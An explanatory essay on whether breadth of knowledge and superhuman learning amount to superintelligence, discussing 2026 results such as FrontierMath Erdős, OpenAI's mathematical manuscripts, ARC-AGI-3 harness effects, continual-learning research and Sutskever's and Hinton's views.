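One success doesn't show how often a model would succeed. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a more systematic test. From the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, Bloom picked 68 that he thought were important and difficult. Five models got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They had no internet access but had an offline collection of mathematics papers. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

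GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. This is strong evidence that broad knowledge isn't enough for superhuman ability. All five models had presumably been trained on most published mathematics, and Epoch gave them the same papers to consult. Claude Fable 5, which solved none, had led the factual recall benchmark AA-Omniscience a month earlier. Astra wasn't in that ranking, so it may recall even more facts, but a few extra facts seem unlikely to explain its two solutions.

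Epoch made further attempts with Astra, using bigger budgets and different set-ups, which brought the total to five solved problems at a cost of over $220,000. The successful attempts on the three additional problems each cost at least $363, above the original $300 limit. The model's stored knowledge was the same as before, so more searching probably helped. Astra solved none of the other 63 problems in 172 attempts.

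The scores partly reflect the requirement to write proofs in Lean. When another OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. A model might therefore find a proof but run out of money while formalising it. A low score also doesn't show that the models are worse than people, since no person had solved any of the 68 problems.

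### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unnamed internal model. They are grouped into 372 families of results across algebra, geometry, logic, number theory and theoretical computer science. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

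Mathematicians are still checking the manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported at the end of November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but expects errors, possibly serious, among those without a Lean proof. An independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the results. Some manuscripts are so badly written that even specialists can't follow them.

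Even with a Lean proof, someone has to check that the formal statement matches the paper. OpenAI's best-known result, a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, came with a Lean proof in September. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team then found that the Lean proof doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

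If most of the 722 manuscripts hold up, they meet Patel's challenge as he stated it. No mathematician works at research level in all of these fields, so breadth explains how one system could get results in so many. Breadth doesn't explain how the system solved any particular problem, or why it failed on so many of the 4,000 problems, since the system had the same knowledge for all of them.

Knowledge clearly mattered within each field. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* cites an analysis by the engineer Will DePue, who found that the most cited researcher was Osamu Fujino, an algebraic geometer at Kyoto University, with 120 citations in 37 manuscripts. A system that builds on Fujino's results needs deep knowledge of algebraic geometry, but it probably doesn't need to know about Raynaud's syndrome.

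The amount of search varied widely. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly all the October results came from one agent with one instruction, sometimes after several tries. For Navier–Stokes, the company used about 10,000 agents for about 88 hours, equivalent to one agent working continuously for about a hundred years. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, say that OpenAI also used their data and ideas, which the company denies. If they are right, the result came partly from knowledge that wasn't public.

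Patel had asked why models don't notice things, and only answering other people's questions doesn't quite count as noticing. Several mathematicians suspect the model came up with some of the October problems itself, because they are too specific for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. OpenAI didn't reply when Scientific American asked.

### An enzyme system in viruses

Biology offers a less certain case. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its Claude agents had made a discovery with only high-level direction from its scientists. About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 to examine more closely. One agent noticed short, repeating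 pieces of DNA next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

Biologists already knew the enzyme, but Anthropic says that Claude appears to have been first to recognise the larger system around it. Nobody knows yet what the system does, and other scientists haven't reviewed the preprint. A researcher at the University of Copenhagen disputes the credit, saying that his group had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's result matches the group's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic has denied the suggestion that the discovery wasn't Claude's own.

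According to Anthropic, most of the work was search. A database of DNA isn't human knowledge in the usual sense, because nobody had read those 200,000 genes and understood what they meant. Claude needed to know enough biology to see that the repeats were odd, as a good specialist would. It then had to look at far more sequences than a specialist has time for. If the Copenhagen researcher is right about where the idea came from, the case shows very little about discovery by AI.

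### Is breadth sufficient, or necessary?

Broad knowledge isn't enough for superintelligence. The workable version of the knowledge condition covers questions that at least one living person could answer with a day's thought. This excludes open problems, so a system could meet the condition without ever solving one. Even on the questions it covers, the system only has to match the best person in each field, while superintelligence requires it to be far better.

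Broad knowledge gives a kind of superhuman ability when it is combined with decent reasoning. For example, a patient might need advice that draws on pharmacology, Brazilian tax law and the rules for flying with oxygen. A system that knows all three subjects and reasons about as well as a competent professional would beat any individual at that task, though perhaps not a team of three specialists. The number of problems that cross fields may be very large.

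A system doesn't need broad knowledge to be superhuman in a single field. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying any human games. But superintelligence has to cover virtually all fields, and in many of them a system can't work out the facts by reasoning alone. A brilliant reasoner could rediscover much of number theory that way, but couldn't work out what a court decided in 1954.

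A superintelligent system needs a great deal of human knowledge, or a quick way of getting it, but not all of it. A machine that surpassed every expert in medicine, law and engineering would still be superintelligent if it had never heard of Raynaud's syndrome, as long as it could look the syndrome up and understand what it read.

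## What it would mean to surpass people in learning

A system that looks up Raynaud's syndrome and understands what it reads has learned something, at least for the moment. Whether it learned better than a person would depends on the measure. Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, take up Finnish. Ana could be the better learner in at least seven ways:

- Elapsed time: she can hold a conversation after three months, while he needs a year.
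- Data or practice: she gets there with fewer lessons, so her sample efficiency is higher.
- Energy or computation: she uses less of it. Between people the difference is tiny, because every adult brain runs on about 20 watts, but between a brain and a data centre it can be enormous.
- Range: she could learn the violin or tax law just as well.
- Retention: she still speaks Finnish two years later and hasn't lost her Swedish.
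- Transfer: she copes with a dialect that the course never covered.
- Final skill: she ends up speaking it better than he ever will.

People who do well on one of these measures often do well on several others, so the phrase "a good learner" is usually clear enough in everyday speech. But machines can be far ahead of people on one measure and far behind on another.

### Millions of games of Go

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it explored about 1,600 continuations, guided by a neural network that estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. It then adjusted the network so that its estimates better matched the search results and the outcome of the game. After 36 hours it was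 stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. After 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in those 72 hours, or about 19 a second. That is about 34 times the 146,000 games a professional would play by finishing ten every day for forty years. At that rate, AlphaGo Zero had played about 200,000 games after three hours, more than the professional would in a career, but it still played like a beginner, capturing stones whenever it could.

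AlphaGo Zero reached a higher level than any human and did so in far less time, but it learned far less from each game. Comparing the number of games played is a little unfair, because professionals also learn from teachers and from centuries of recorded games, and AlphaGo Zero had neither.

It did badly on range and transfer. Its network accepted only the standard board of 19 by 19 lines, while a professional could play on a 17 by 17 board after a few minutes' thought. Even on the standard board, programs of this kind can fail in unfamiliar positions. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that also learned mainly by playing itself. They found that KataGo often fails to detect the danger when an opponent slowly surrounds one of its large ring-shaped groups, which a decent club player would notice. Kellin Pelrine, a strong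 amateur, learned to exploit this weakness and won 14 of 15 games in 2023.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child meets up to about 100 million words by early adolescence. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which it released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average, so the ratio is

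(15 trillion × 0.75) / 100 million ≈ 110,000

At the child's pace, reading that much would take nearly one and a half million years.

The ratio between AI and human learning is very different for time than for energy. Meta reports that training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million chip-hours, on chips that draw up to 700 watts each. With 16,000 chips running at once, that is about 80 days.

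| | Child up to age 13 | Largest Llama 3.1 model |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 13 years | About 80 days |
| Words | 100 million | About 11 trillion |
| Energy | About 2,300 kWh (brain only) | About 22 million kWh (chips only) |

The model was about sixty times faster than the child but used over nine thousand times as much energy in total. Per word, it used about a twelfth as much energy as the child.

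The two learners also ended up with different abilities. The model can answer questions about contract law and write computer programs, which few thirteen-year-olds can do. Some BabyLM entries did about as well on grammar tests as models trained on trillions of words, so much of the extra reading probably teaches facts and subjects rather than grammar.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that a child takes in much more than words. He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. That comes to about 115 trillion bytes, roughly twice as much as Llama's text. But most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children born blind learn to talk at close to the usual pace, so vision can't explain most of the difference.

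### What evolution supplied

Another reply is that the child had a head start, because hundreds of millions of years of natural selection shaped the brain before the child heard a word. Infants a few months old look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another, which suggests that they didn't expect it. If the experience of all the child's ancestors counts as training, the child may have needed more data than the model.

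But evolution can pass on very little of that experience. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The genome has no room for Finnish vocabulary, but it may well have room for a good way of learning and a few expectations about objects and people. Evolution can therefore explain why children learn from so little data, but learning from so little is still an advantage.

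One could also treat a model's training as its evolution. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the main stage of training "crappy evolution" in a 2025 interview with Patel. On this view, the 15 trillion tokens are the model's inheritance, and its own learning begins when a user gives it something new. The model looks much more like a quick learner, since it can pick up the rules of a card game from one page. Both ways of counting are defensible if one treats the child and the model alike, which rules out ignoring the child's inheritance while counting the model's training as experience.

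### Chollet's measure

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a way to account for head starts in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". He doesn't measure skill alone because a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at one task with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

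In simplified form, his formula is

intelligence = the average, over a set of tasks, of GD / (P + E)

where:

- GD is the generalisation difficulty, the share of a task's solution that the training doesn't already give away. If an exam repeats the homework, GD is close to zero.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the learner had before starting.
- E stands for experience, the amount of information about the solution that the learner receives along the way. Repeating something that the learner has already absorbed adds nothing to E, but repeating something that it missed the first time does. A slow learner therefore accumulates a large E.

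The full formula also weights each task and averages over the courses of training that could bring the learner to the required level.

Suppose Ana and Ben learn a new card game to the same standard, and GD is 0.6 for both. Ana has hardly played cards before, while Ben has played a closely related game for years.

| | Priors (P) | Experience (E) | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 |
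| Ben | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 |

Ben needed only a quarter as much experience, so he is more sample-efficient, but by Chollet's measure Ana is the better learner because Ben already knew most of the game. Similarly, training a model on ten thousand card games would raise its P, so it would get less credit for mastering the next one quickly.

Nobody can calculate these numbers exactly. Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result, and no general procedure can find that program. Universal intelligence, the measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, has the same problem. Priors are especially hard to estimate because we have no list of what a brain or a language model already knows. The formula also leaves out time and energy, though Chollet suggests similar measures could cover them.

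A high score on Chollet's measure wouldn't mean that a system can do much. In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) distinguishes "synchronic capability", what a system can do at a given time, from "diachronic capability", how well it moves on to new tasks. Ng treats Chollet's measure as a test of diachronic capability. A machine could therefore do every existing job very well but learn new ones slowly, or learn quickly but be useless at first. A performance definition of superintelligence mostly tests synchronic capability, while the learning condition tests diachronic capability.

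### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet helped found the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that turns his idea into tests. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of 135 small video games, most of them private. In each game, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to experiment to work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

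The designers tried to keep priors small and equal. The games require only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things can fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The designers also wanted every game to be new. To check whether two games were too alike, they asked whether one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

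The score depends on how many actions the player needs. Let h be the number that a fairly typical successful human took to finish a level on first meeting it, and a the number the machine took. The machine's score for the level is

(h / a)²

up to a cap slightly above 100%. If a person finishes in 10 actions and the machine takes 100, the machine gets 1%. If it takes 20, it gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and a level that the machine doesn't finish counts as zero. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them.

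The foundation's earlier report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), equates action efficiency with learning efficiency, but a player also uses actions to carry out a plan. Suppose two players understand a level after 10 moves each. One then reaches the goal in 20 more moves, while the other takes a roundabout route of 40. Their totals are 30 and 50, so if the first player set the human baseline, the second would score 36% despite learning the rules just as fast.

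The human standard is also higher than the average tester's performance. The foundation says that humans can solve every game, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The baseline for each level comes only from people who completed that level. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A machine could therefore score well below 100% and still do better than most people.

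### From 0.50% to 99.9%

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. By late July, OpenAI had reported 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) had reported 30.16% for Anthropic's new model. In September, GPT-6 Astra got very different scores on the same semi-private games with two different harnesses, the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes its moves back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its best result as 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness.

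The harnesses differ in what they keep from one move to the next. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories into summaries, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

Bigio and Sanders had already found that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. With its reasoning retained and compaction turned on, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

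Astra's gap therefore seems to come mostly from memory within a game, which made more difference than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

The Standard harness score is better for comparing companies' models, because every model is tested under the same conditions. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter score is fairer for comparing Astra with a person, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Chollet told The Decoder that letting companies use their own settings raises "a potential parity issue", but he considers this acceptable if the companies clearly report the settings and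 the cost.

### Did Astra learn better than people?

Astra surpassed people by the foundation's measure. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient in their actions than AI even after AI could solve the games.

Astra probably used more energy than the human testers. Its 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The testers earned about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. ARC Prize estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity. The price of Astra's run also covers hardware and profit, so these figures don't give an exact energy ratio, but the difference is large.

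A bigger problem is that counting actions measures E but not P. The designers could limit what the games require, but not what a model had seen before. The foundation suspects that such prior exposure distorted results on its two earlier benchmarks, which used coloured grids. While solving one puzzle, a version of Google's Gemini 3 named the right colours, although the instructions used only numbers and never said which colour each stood for. It had presumably learned the code from similar puzzles in training. A company could also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them until it had little left to learn during the test.

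ARC-AGI-3's private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes this harder but not impossible. Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's sudden gain, and The Decoder considers specially labelled data and targeted reinforcement learning plausible causes. If Astra had practised on thousands of similar games, it would be like Ben at the card table, with little experience of this game but plenty of priors. Human testers have priors too, because many have played video games since childhood, but they probably haven't played thousands of games designed to resemble the test.

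Researchers also disagree about why the early scores were low. The foundation argued that models could perceive the grids well enough, because a harness built by people who knew some of the games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one of them. On another game, the same harness left the score at 0%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) takes the opposite view in its subtitle, "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". People see the grid as a picture, but a model may receive it as thousands of numbers. If perception was the main obstacle, scores have risen since March partly because models read the grids better.

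The evidence probably supports only the limited conclusion that Astra can learn the rules of small, self-contained games from fewer moves than most people need. These games always respond to a move in the same way and have a fixed goal, unlike a new job, where colleagues change their minds and nobody says when the work is finished. ARC Prize itself doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

### Learning that lasts

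Playing the games did not change Astra's parameters. In a new conversation without notes, it would have to work out a game's rules again, while a person would probably remember at least some of them.

Ng argues that intelligence doesn't require learning. Ng says a language model with fixed parameters that always gives the same output for the same input clearly can't learn, but can still solve problems. The conclusion is reasonable, but Ng overstates the example, because such a model could still pick up a rule within its context window.

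A frozen model retains everything its parameters already contain, but it is hard to add something new without damaging the rest. Each parameter contributes to many skills, so changes that teach the model a new fact can disturb thousands of old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. People forget too, but learning a new fact doesn't usually make them lose an unrelated skill.

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning after deployment without this kind of loss. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured this loss in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). After ordinary training on new facts, a model's score on older general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. They then tried a model with a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots it used much more for the new facts than for other text. This model learned the new facts equally well, and its score on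 the older questions fell by only 11%.

Adam Zweiger and colleagues took another approach in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). Their model, SEAL, reads a passage, writes its own study notes and then trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards notes that improve its later answers. Without the passage in its context window, the model correctly answered about 33% of questions on it before this training and 47% after, about the same as with notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But as it trained on more passages one after another, it did worse on the earlier ones.

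In November 2026 Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues reported a model that edits its parameters directly. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model received its own parameters, a set of graded answers to practice maths problems, and a programming workspace without the usual training tools. It could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. It submitted three edits in eight sessions, and the best raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

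That is a lasting change, but it isn't yet continual learning, because every session started from the original parameters and the gains didn't add up. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them, and nobody outside the team appears to have repeated the result. A blog post from MIT earlier that month described a much larger gain, from 7.9% to 48.1% on a maths test, but there GPT-6 Astra edited a small model. This is closer to an expert modifying a model than to a model learning from experience.

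Other researchers work on systems that act in the physical world. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes work by Ying Wang, LeCun and others on a world model, a program that predicts what will happen if a robot takes a given action. Their model adjusts during planning if its predictions turn out wrong, for instance because an object is lighter than expected.

### Can notes replace changes to the model?

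Companies mostly avoid the problem by storing what a system learns outside its parameters. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) profiles a start-up whose software learns how an organisation works and adds that knowledge to employees' requests before they reach a large AI model. Without such help, the article reports, organisations have to guide these models repeatedly, as if they were new employees. Mark Girolami, the company's chief scientist, thinks the failure to learn on the job comes mainly from how developers design and deploy AI systems, and isn't necessarily a basic limit of the technology. His company would benefit if he were right, because it sells a remedy that leaves the underlying model unchanged.

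For facts, notes may be good enough. An office manager who keeps the suppliers' phone numbers in a book does the job as well as one who has memorised them. Skills are harder to get from notes. Ryle's stupid chess player could have every maxim written down and still lose, and nobody learns the violin just by rereading a page of tips. A language model can sometimes get more from notes than these examples suggest, because a few good examples in its context window can improve how it does a task. But a year at work contains more experience than a context window can hold, so someone or something has to choose which parts to include.

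The proposed definition doesn't specify where a system must keep what it has learned. If a system's notes work as well as a person's memory, there is no good reason to disqualify it for relying on them.

### A standard for the learning condition

The learning condition could require a machine to beat people on all seven measures, but energy use doesn't seem to belong among them. A machine that mastered any trade in a week from a handful of lessons would surpass people in learning even if it used as much electricity as a town. Elapsed time matters, since few people would consider a machine a better learner if it needed only one lesson but took thirty years to learn from it.

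A learning curve combines practice with final skill, because it shows how well a learner does after each amount of practice. Let M(t, e) be the machine's skill at task t after e hours of lessons and practice, and H(t, e) the skill of the person it competes against. The machine learns t better if

M(t, e) > H(t, e) for every e up to an agreed limit

provided that it takes no longer than the person. AlphaGo Zero fails this test if an hour of practice means the same number of games for both, since a person who had played a thousand games would have beaten it easily at that stage. Requiring a lead at every point may be too strict, and an examiner might ignore the first hour or two.

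The examiner would test range and transfer by choosing many different tasks, all unlike anything in the machine's training, and including problems that the lessons didn't cover. A later retention test would also check both learners' older skills, to show what they had lost.

The definition also depends on which people the AI has to surpass. An ordinary adult sets a fairly low standard, because most adults learn most subjects slowly. The standard is much higher if the AI has to surpass the best learner in each subject, since it would then have to learn the violin faster than a musical prodigy and algebra faster than a mathematical one.

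## Whether a superhuman learner is already superintelligent

A machine that could learn the violin, algebra and everything else better than any prodigy might still be unable to play a scale on its first day. Calling it superintelligent at that point makes sense only if the word refers to the ability to learn. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, comes close to that view.

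### Sutskever's 15-year-old

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever argued that the term AGI has misled people. It arose in reaction to "narrow AI", such as chess programs, and came to suggest a finished mind that can do everything. By that standard a human isn't an AGI, he said, because each person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. He pictures a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows very little but could go off to become a programmer or a doctor, and would learn each job through a period of trial and error. Patel asked whether he meant a mind that can learn every job rather than one that can already do them all, and Sutskever said yes.

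This view drops the knowledge condition and may also weaken the learning condition. When Patel asked for a forecast, he described a system that learns as well as a human and becomes superhuman as a result. Sutskever answered "5 to 20" years and didn't correct the description. So the system may only have to learn as well as people do, and surpass them later in what it can do.

Sutskever thinks current methods are far from producing such a student, because models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to new situations. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Patel expected the second to have the better career. Sutskever agreed, and said that models are like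 the first student, only more so. He thinks this could explain why a model that excels on hard tests can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when the user complains about the second.

He also answered people who credit evolution with the human advantage. Evolution could explain why a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, since our ancestors needed good eyesight. But mathematics and coding are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so people who learn them well probably have a better general method of learning. This inference isn't certain, because mathematics may draw on older abilities such as language and a sense of space. The claim about models is also a little out of date. GPT-6 Astra has since learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most people need, though a small game is much easier to learn than a job.

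### Copies that pool what they learn

Patel suggested that a learner no better than a human could still become superintelligent. Copies of one model would work throughout the economy, each learning a different job, and would then combine what they had learned, which people can't do because they can't merge their minds. This would produce a single model that could do every job, even if it never improved its own software.

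Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, explains how digital systems can. The same program runs identically on different computers, so thousands of copies can start with the same parameters, study different data and then average their changes. If N copies would change a parameter w by the amounts Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, they all adopt the new value

w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / N, where n = N

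Afterwards the copies are identical again, and each has learned something from data that only the others saw. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Brains can't share knowledge this way because no two have the same wiring. A pupil has to imitate what a teacher says and does, and Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process".

In *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, an undated interview excerpt from CEOInterviews, Hinton says that copies of an AI model with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits at a time. Speech carries roughly 40 bits a second, so saying that much aloud would take nearly 800 years. Many of those bits are probably redundant, so the comparison overstates the machines' advantage.

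Averaging works well in training, when the copies often exchange small changes. It might work much less well for copies that have spent a year in different jobs. Suppose the copy in a law firm needs a parameter to rise by 0.3, and the copy in a hospital needs it to fall by 0.1. The average is a rise of 0.1, which suits neither job.

The copies could instead share records of their experience and train on those. Genewein and colleagues list this as an advantage of digital systems, but they warn that observing someone else's decisions can be too little to learn how to make them. For example, a record might show that a doctor sent a patient home but leave out what she saw that convinced her he was fine. A copy that learned from the record might send home patients who should have stayed.

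Sutskever expects less from copies than Patel does. He thinks competing companies will specialise, with one having the best system for litigation and another the best for some other complicated business, because nobody will want to repeat a rival's investment. Patel objected that one company could assign a copy to every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said his strong intuition was that things wouldn't go that way. He also expects diminishing returns from copies of a single researcher, since a team needs people who think differently. This is a good reason to doubt that a million copies would have a million times as many ideas. The lack of diversity matters less for learning established jobs, because each copy would be doing different work.

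If copies of an AI can pool what they learn, the combined system could learn many occupations quickly. A person who needed five years for each of a thousand occupations would take 5,000 years to learn them all, while a thousand copies learning at the same speed, one occupation each, would take five. But the combined system might be only as good at each occupation as a competent human. It would resemble Bostrom's collective superintelligence in having many members, but it might not outperform humans by the large margin he requires.

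### From better learning to general superiority

A machine that learns better than people might seem bound to get that margin in the end. The argument goes:

1. People learn all their intellectual skills.
2. A machine that surpasses people in learning can learn every skill that they can.
3. Because it learns better, it will end up much better than people at each skill.
4. So it will become superintelligent.

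The first step is true of law and chemistry, but people may not learn everything that makes them competent. Sutskever recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve little puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions are part of a built-in value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, doesn't need to finish the game to know something went wrong. If evolution supplied part of this value function, a machine could study every business textbook and still run a company badly. Sutskever allows that a model might learn it from human text.

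One could reply that a machine with such poor judgement wouldn't learn management well, and so wouldn't surpass people in learning. This saves the argument by requiring the machine to be better than people at learning every kind of skill. The second step then becomes true by definition, but it gets harder to tell whether a real machine meets the stricter condition, because an examiner who has seen it learn many skills brilliantly can't be sure that its design allows it to learn the rest.

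Designs often do set such limits, because the assumptions that make a learner fast can also hold it back. Suppose a program is built to assume that every relationship is a straight line. It needs only two measurements to learn how a taxi fare depends on distance, while a program without that assumption might need dozens. But the first program can never learn the curved path of a thrown ball, however many throws it observes. Genewein and colleagues point out that strong built-in assumptions tend to lower the best performance a system can reach over a wide range of tasks, and that more computing power won't remove the limit.

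The third step is the weakest, because a machine can reach human level faster than people do without going far beyond it. Suppose a person's skill after t years of study is 100(1 − e^(−t/2)) and the machine's is 100(1 − e^(−5t)). Both rise quickly at first and then level off just below 100.

| Years of study | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 99 |
| 5 | 92 | Almost 100 |
| 10 | 99 | Almost 100 |

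The machine is ahead of the person throughout, so it learns better by the learning-curve standard. After ten years, though, its lead is less than one point. It could replace experienced experts in this field, but it wouldn't greatly outperform them.

How many fields are like this depends partly on where the feedback comes from. In Go, the rules determine who has won, so AlphaGo Zero could keep improving after it surpassed every human player. A machine that learns to write by pleasing human judges may stop improving once they can no longer tell which of two drafts is better.

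Genewein and colleagues call a related worry the abstraction barrier. They imagine training a modern model on as much text as models are trained on today, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. People developed general relativity after centuries of observation and argument. A superhuman learner should need fewer observations than people did, but somebody would still have to make those observations.

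A faster mind can't always shorten the time observations take, because nobody can simulate a living organism or an economy precisely enough to replace every experiment. Suppose doctors want to find the dose of a drug that prevents relapses for five years, and each trial depends on the result of the one before. If human researchers need six trials, they take 30 years. A machine that chose its trials better might need only two, but those would still take ten years. A machine would also have to wait a full school year to learn whether a school's new timetable works for that long.

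### Ability on the first day

Even if the argument succeeds, it is only a prediction about what the machine will become. By the standard definition, Sutskever's student isn't superintelligent while it can't draft a contract or read an X-ray, even if it will probably learn to do both.

Everyday use of the word "intelligent" fits Sutskever's view better. People may well call a bright child more intelligent than a mediocre accountant, even though the accountant can do far more. Ng's distinction between what a system can do now and how well it moves on to new tasks is a little like the difference between a car's position and its speed, since a faster car can still be behind if it started later.

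The same distinction matters for AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes the best possible use of its experience on average across all computable environments. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so one should compare it with the method that trained a language model, or with the trained model only after giving AIXI the same training data. Similarly, one should compare Sutskever's student with doctors only after the student has had a chance to study medicine.

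In practice, the difference between potential and ability shrinks as learning gets faster. If a machine can learn a field in much less time than it has for a task, it can learn the field first and then do the task. Genewein and colleagues would give an ASI about a year for a problem that takes tens of thousands of experts ten years. A machine that knew nothing about the subject at the start could pass this test by spending the first month learning it and the other eleven working on the problem. But if the machine still had to learn medicine, it could not help a patient whose heart had just stopped, because treatment has to start within minutes.

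If T were an afternoon in every field, calling the machine superintelligent from the start would be only a slight exaggeration. If T were five years, the claim would be a forecast, and it could turn out wrong if nobody taught the machine or let it practise. A regulator might still want to act on the first day. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill covers systems that someone could easily modify to meet its definition, and a machine that needs only an afternoon of study raises the same concern.

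### Block's lookup machine

The opposite case is a frozen model that far outperforms every expert when its training ends but can't learn anything more. It fails the proposed definition, but a performance definition seems to include it. Ng's deterministic model supports including it, though that model can still pick up rules from its context window, so it isn't a pure example of a model that can't learn.

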